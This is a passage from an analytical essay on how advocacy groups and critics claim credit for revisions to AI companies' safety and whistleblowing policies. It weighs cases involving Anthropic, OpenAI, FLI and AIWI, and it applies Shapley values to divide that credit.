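Advocacy groups have to show their donors results. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI thanks its donors and says its researchers "fielded a growing number of requests for expert input", some from AI companies writing safety policies. The claim is modest, since being asked for input doesn't mean changing a policy, but nobody can check it because GovAI doesn't name the companies. Their names could matter for version 3.1 of the RSP, because Williams and Freund both work at GovAI. If Anthropic was one of the companies, they may have had a more direct way to reach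 its drafters than a blog post.

Some claims are vague enough to fit any outcome. In July 2026 Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), said its survey of AI companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). His evidence was that five of the nine companies had completed it, which suggests that they care about their grades. But FLI's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. FLI asked Anthropic to reverse course on version 3.0, but version 3.4, still current on 2 December, does not restore the old promise.

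Developers sometimes prefer their changes to look unprompted, because a company that visibly gives in to pressure can expect more of it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a dispute in July 2024 over OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements, which seemed to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures. That October, it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

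The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, gives a less flattering account in its *Call on AI Companies*, saying that OpenAI published the policy only after public pressure. This is probably right, because three months after the row, OpenAI published a document on the same subject, when none of its main competitors had done so.

### Two campaigns and their results

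In *Announcing The Midas Project*, Johnston (2024) launched a campaign group and demanded that Cognition, a startup that makes AI coding agents, publish a safety policy based on evaluations. The Midas Project later said in a funding application that the campaign had got "some response" from Cognition, which had released an acceptable use policy.

An acceptable use policy doesn't match the campaign's demand, because it tells customers what they may not do with a product, whereas the campaign wanted Cognition to test for dangerous capabilities. Software companies commonly publish such policies, so Cognition may well have needed one anyway. Cognition apparently still hadn't met the main demand eighteen months after the campaign began, since it is not among the twelve companies with safety policies that METR listed in December 2025.

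The Midas Project told potential funders that it didn't think the campaign had been strong enough yet. Johnston ranked the group first on a ballot to divide money among charities, then conceded that this felt "a bit icky" and that most of the group's value was speculative.

AIWI's campaign is harder to judge. In July 2025 it began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 people and groups signed on. That December, Anthropic published a policy on how staff can report violations of the RSP. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) mentions the campaign as context but doesn't claim that it caused the publication. It even calls Anthropic the first company to publish "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure".

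AIWI had a reason to give Anthropic the credit. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that he hoped more companies would follow Anthropic's lead, and they are more likely to do so if he praises the first company than if he boasts of having pushed it. But AIWI had been lobbying companies publicly and privately. California's SB 53, which expands protection for whistleblowers and was due to take effect two weeks later, added regulatory pressure.

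According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), published in November, Anthropic said in a survey response that it had a non-public policy and expected to share more "in the near future". Anthropic had therefore probably decided before December to publish something, but the campaign could still have been the reason.

Comparing Anthropic with its competitors is more informative. AIWI made the same demand of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and SB 53 was also about to apply to them or their parent companies. None of the three had published a full policy by 18 December. The campaign and the law were not enough to make a company publish within five months, so something about Anthropic must have mattered. It had openly supported SB 53 and already had a policy to publish. AIWI may have contributed to the decision or its timing, but it would need a dated message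 or an account from someone at Anthropic to show that.

Anthropic also didn't fully meet the demand. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which launched the campaign, asked for complete policies, but Anthropic's document covered only violations of the RSP and left other misconduct to policies it hadn't published.

By the time OpenAI updated its own whistleblowing policy in 2026, there were more possible causes. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026) mentions Anthropic's example, SB 53, the EU's AI Act and AIWI's campaign. The order of events doesn't show whether OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, as the headline suggests, or its lawyers were responding to the new laws.

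AIWI is careful about such claims elsewhere. It says an EU reporting channel for whistleblowers has features "consistent with" its recommendations, but doesn't claim that its recommendations led to them. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, and AIWI calls the direct link between his case and later policy "unknown".

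### Predicting a change and causing it

Critics also claim credit for having been right, which readers can easily mistake for a claim of influence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, posted a long comment there on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, discussing a dozen conversations with Anthropic staff. Habryka writes that he repeatedly told people, online and at events, that Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed hackers and would change its requirement to do so before it had to meet it. Anthropic changed the requirement in version 3.0, and Habryka's comment includes the words "I told you so".

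Several replies help assess this. One commenter conceded that Habryka's view of RSPs had "aged better than mine", which is decent evidence that the two had disagreed beforehand. Another, who knew the AI security field, agreed that the promise had been foolish but doubted that it had misled people in that field. Habryka answered that he meant people outside computer security. A third asked whether the US government's use of Claude for classified work showed that strong security was possible. Others replied that government networks have been breached too, and that copies of the model are also in ordinary data centres.

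So Habryka very probably did make the prediction. But nothing in the exchange suggests that his warnings changed the RSP, and his own account suggests they didn't, since he says that almost every Anthropic employee he spoke to dismissed them. It is also hard to infer influence from a good prediction, because the better the critic's reasons, the more likely the developer is to reach the same conclusion independently. If security against states was out of reach, Anthropic was likely to discover that by trying to achieve it.

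A prediction can still cause the change it describes. Someone at Anthropic might have dismissed Habryka's argument in 2024, remembered it a year later and used it to persuade colleagues. The prediction's accuracy is not evidence of such influence, but a message from that employee would be.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar claim after the release of version 3.0, asking people to accept that he had been "right to call it empty". In another discussion of the release, a commenter who had searched with an AI model's help and found nothing that specific asked for a link to where Yudkowsky had said so in advance. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had made such predictions at a conference in 2024, in a long conversation with Anthropic staff that more than thirty people could hear.

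The commenter thought that most people could learn little from a prediction they couldn't read. That is a reasonable standard for judging a forecaster, because witnesses may remember the wording differently and forget the predictions that failed. For a claim of influence, however, the conversation might be better evidence than a blog post. Anthropic staff took part in the conversation, so the criticism reached the company, but perhaps nobody there read the post.

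In the same discussion, somebody asked for "receipts" from people who had warned Anthropic that its thresholds were too ambiguous. A critic who had made that complaint could only say, "It's something I thought in my head." Another commenter found a recorded conversation in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had said that setting thresholds was surprisingly hard. If Anthropic's leaders already saw the problem, they had less need for critics to point it out. SaferAI, an outside group, did publicly call the policy vague in October 2024. That complaint would support a claim to have raised the issue early, but not a claim to have predicted how the thresholds would fail.

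### Did Anthropic's first RSP influence its competitors?

Developers also make claims about their own influence. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its RSP, it wrote that the first version had encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework 90 days after the first RSP. Google DeepMind took 241 days, almost eight months, which is longer than "a few months" suggests.

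There is some evidence for the claim. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with policies based on the same idea, that more dangerous capabilities require stronger protections. Both later cited Anthropic's work in their own documents. A company would also have had a reason to write a safety policy after seeing a competitor praised for one.

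But METR had developed the idea and was promoting it, so all three companies could have taken it from the same source. Johnston similarly points out that many independent experts helped develop and advocate these policies. Around the British summit in autumn 2023, governments were also pressing companies to explain their safety practices, and the coming Seoul pledge may have prompted Google DeepMind's framework.

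Other organisations explain the spread of these policies differently. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, write that twelve companies published frameworks "following the AI Seoul Summit", although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before it. FLI connects later updates to legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Each account leaves out causes that the others include, and Anthropic's is the one that favours Anthropic.

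Anthropic's example probably did contribute to OpenAI's decision, or at least to its timing. "Encourage" is a weak word, so the claim may well be true as written. A stronger claim, that OpenAI would have had no framework without Anthropic, would be much harder to show. A draft of the Preparedness Framework from before 19 September 2023 would be strong evidence against this stronger claim, and an internal message urging OpenAI to match Anthropic would support it.

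Anthropic hoped for what it called a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. When the Seoul deadline arrived in February 2025, Johnston graded the published policies and didn't "sense much urgency or rigor". Karnofsky has also become less confident that companies compete on the text of their policies. He now thinks it more likely that a few companies with committed employees do good things and others copy what they can see. If he is right, Anthropic's example may have spread the practice of publishing a policy without making the policies much better.

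The same reasoning also applies to changes that Anthropic would not want credit for. For example, Anthropic adopted an exit clause for competitors six months before OpenAI adopted a similar one. If being first is good evidence that Anthropic encouraged others to adopt safety policies, it is also evidence that Anthropic encouraged OpenAI to add an exit clause. In both cases, being first is only weak evidence unless something else shows that the second company was following the first.

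### Dividing the credit

When several causes contributed to a revision, funders may want to know how much credit each one deserves. The usual tool is the *Shapley value*. To calculate it, an evaluator adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the cause whose addition first makes the revision happen gets all the credit. A cause's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders.

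At Northgate, the invented developer, a letter from either the university lab or the retired regulator would have been enough to change the policy. Whichever writes first gets all the credit, so each gets half when we average over the two possible orders. Each gets this half even though the policy would still have changed if that one had not written.

Now add a law that would also have been enough. Three causes can arrive in six orders, and each comes first in two of them, so each gets 2/6, or a third. In general, if there are *n* causes, the share of cause *i* is

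φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other causes, including the empty set. Here |*S*| is the number of causes in *S*, and *v* is 1 if a set of causes would produce the revision and 0 otherwise.

| What would have been enough | Each critic's share | Remaining share | Does removing one critic prevent the revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either critic | 1/2 | None | No |
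| Only both critics together | 1/2 | None | Yes |
| Either critic, or a law | 1/3 | Law: 1/3 | No |
| Willing staff together with either critic | 1/6 | Staff: 2/3 | No |

The shares always add up to one, so two critics can't each claim full credit when reporting to their funders. An investigator who is unsure which row applies can average the shares, weighting each row by its probability. If there is a 60% chance that the law was also enough and a 40% chance that only the critics mattered, each critic's expected share is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.4.

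AIWI and FLI are a real example of two critics making the same demand. FLI recommended in July 2025 that Anthropic publish its whistleblowing policy, and AIWI began its campaign later that month. If either demand alone would have been enough, each gets half the credit. But AIWI had contributed expertise to FLI's section on whistleblowing. If FLI would not have made the recommendation without that help, AIWI gets all the credit and FLI gets none. FLI invited AIWI to contribute, though, so FLI probably wanted such a section anyway. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received the same demand and did not publish full policies, so the last row of the table may be closest to the truth, with most of the credit going to people at Anthropic.

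A funder can't tell from these shares what its next grant will achieve. Each critic gets a half in the first two rows of the table, but withdrawing one critic's grant would have changed nothing in the first case and would have prevented the revision in the second. A funder choosing between grants needs to know which case it is in.

The shares also depend on how the investigator lists the causes. If the lab and the regulator belonged to one organisation and were listed as a single cause, their combined share in the example with the law would fall from two thirds to a half, even though the letters and the law were the same. The shares don't show whether the revision was an improvement or was worth making. To calculate them, the investigator also has to know what each set of causes would have produced, which is usually what is in dispute.

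### Making later claims easier to check

The simplest way for critics to make their claims of credit easier to check is to publish dated, specific demands in advance. AIWI asked for complete policies that specify who is protected, what kinds of wrongdoing they cover and how investigations work. Anyone can compare that list with what a company later publishes, but a claimed "impact in internal discussions" can't be checked this way.

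Critics should also keep their correspondence, including unanswered messages, and give a dated copy to someone independent if they can't publish it. If a company makes the requested edit, the critic can write to the drafter that week to ask whether the request played a part. The answer will be more reliable than one given two years later for a funder's evaluation. A critic who signs a nondisclosure agreement can try to negotiate an exception for the dates and subjects of messages, since these alone may settle whether a request came before a draft.

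Habryka and Evan Hubinger set up a public prediction market related to the RSP, which at least leaves a dated record. But forecasts are most useful when they separate predicting a change from influencing it. Before publishing a demand, a critic who wants to claim influence should record two probabilities: the chance that the company will make the change by a certain date if the critic stays silent, and the chance if the critic speaks up. A critic who puts these at 60% and 65% can't later claim that the change would have been very unlikely without the critique.

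A more ambitious critic could run a small experiment. Suppose the critic has ten suggestions that seem equally likely to appeal to a company, publishes five chosen at random and leaves the other five sealed with a third party for a year. If the company adopts three of the ten, all three would be from the published five by luck about 8% of the time, because that is true of 10 of the 120 possible sets of three. One such experiment is weak evidence, but several critics could combine their results. The experiment delays some good ideas by a year, so critics shouldn't use it for urgent safety problems.

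Finally, critics should publish their failures. AIWI reported that four of six major companies still had no public whistleblowing policy in December 2025, and Koch disclosed that one company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Funders can ask each group for a complete yearly list of its demands and their outcomes. They would also have to keep funding groups that report many failures, because otherwise those groups would soon stop reporting them.
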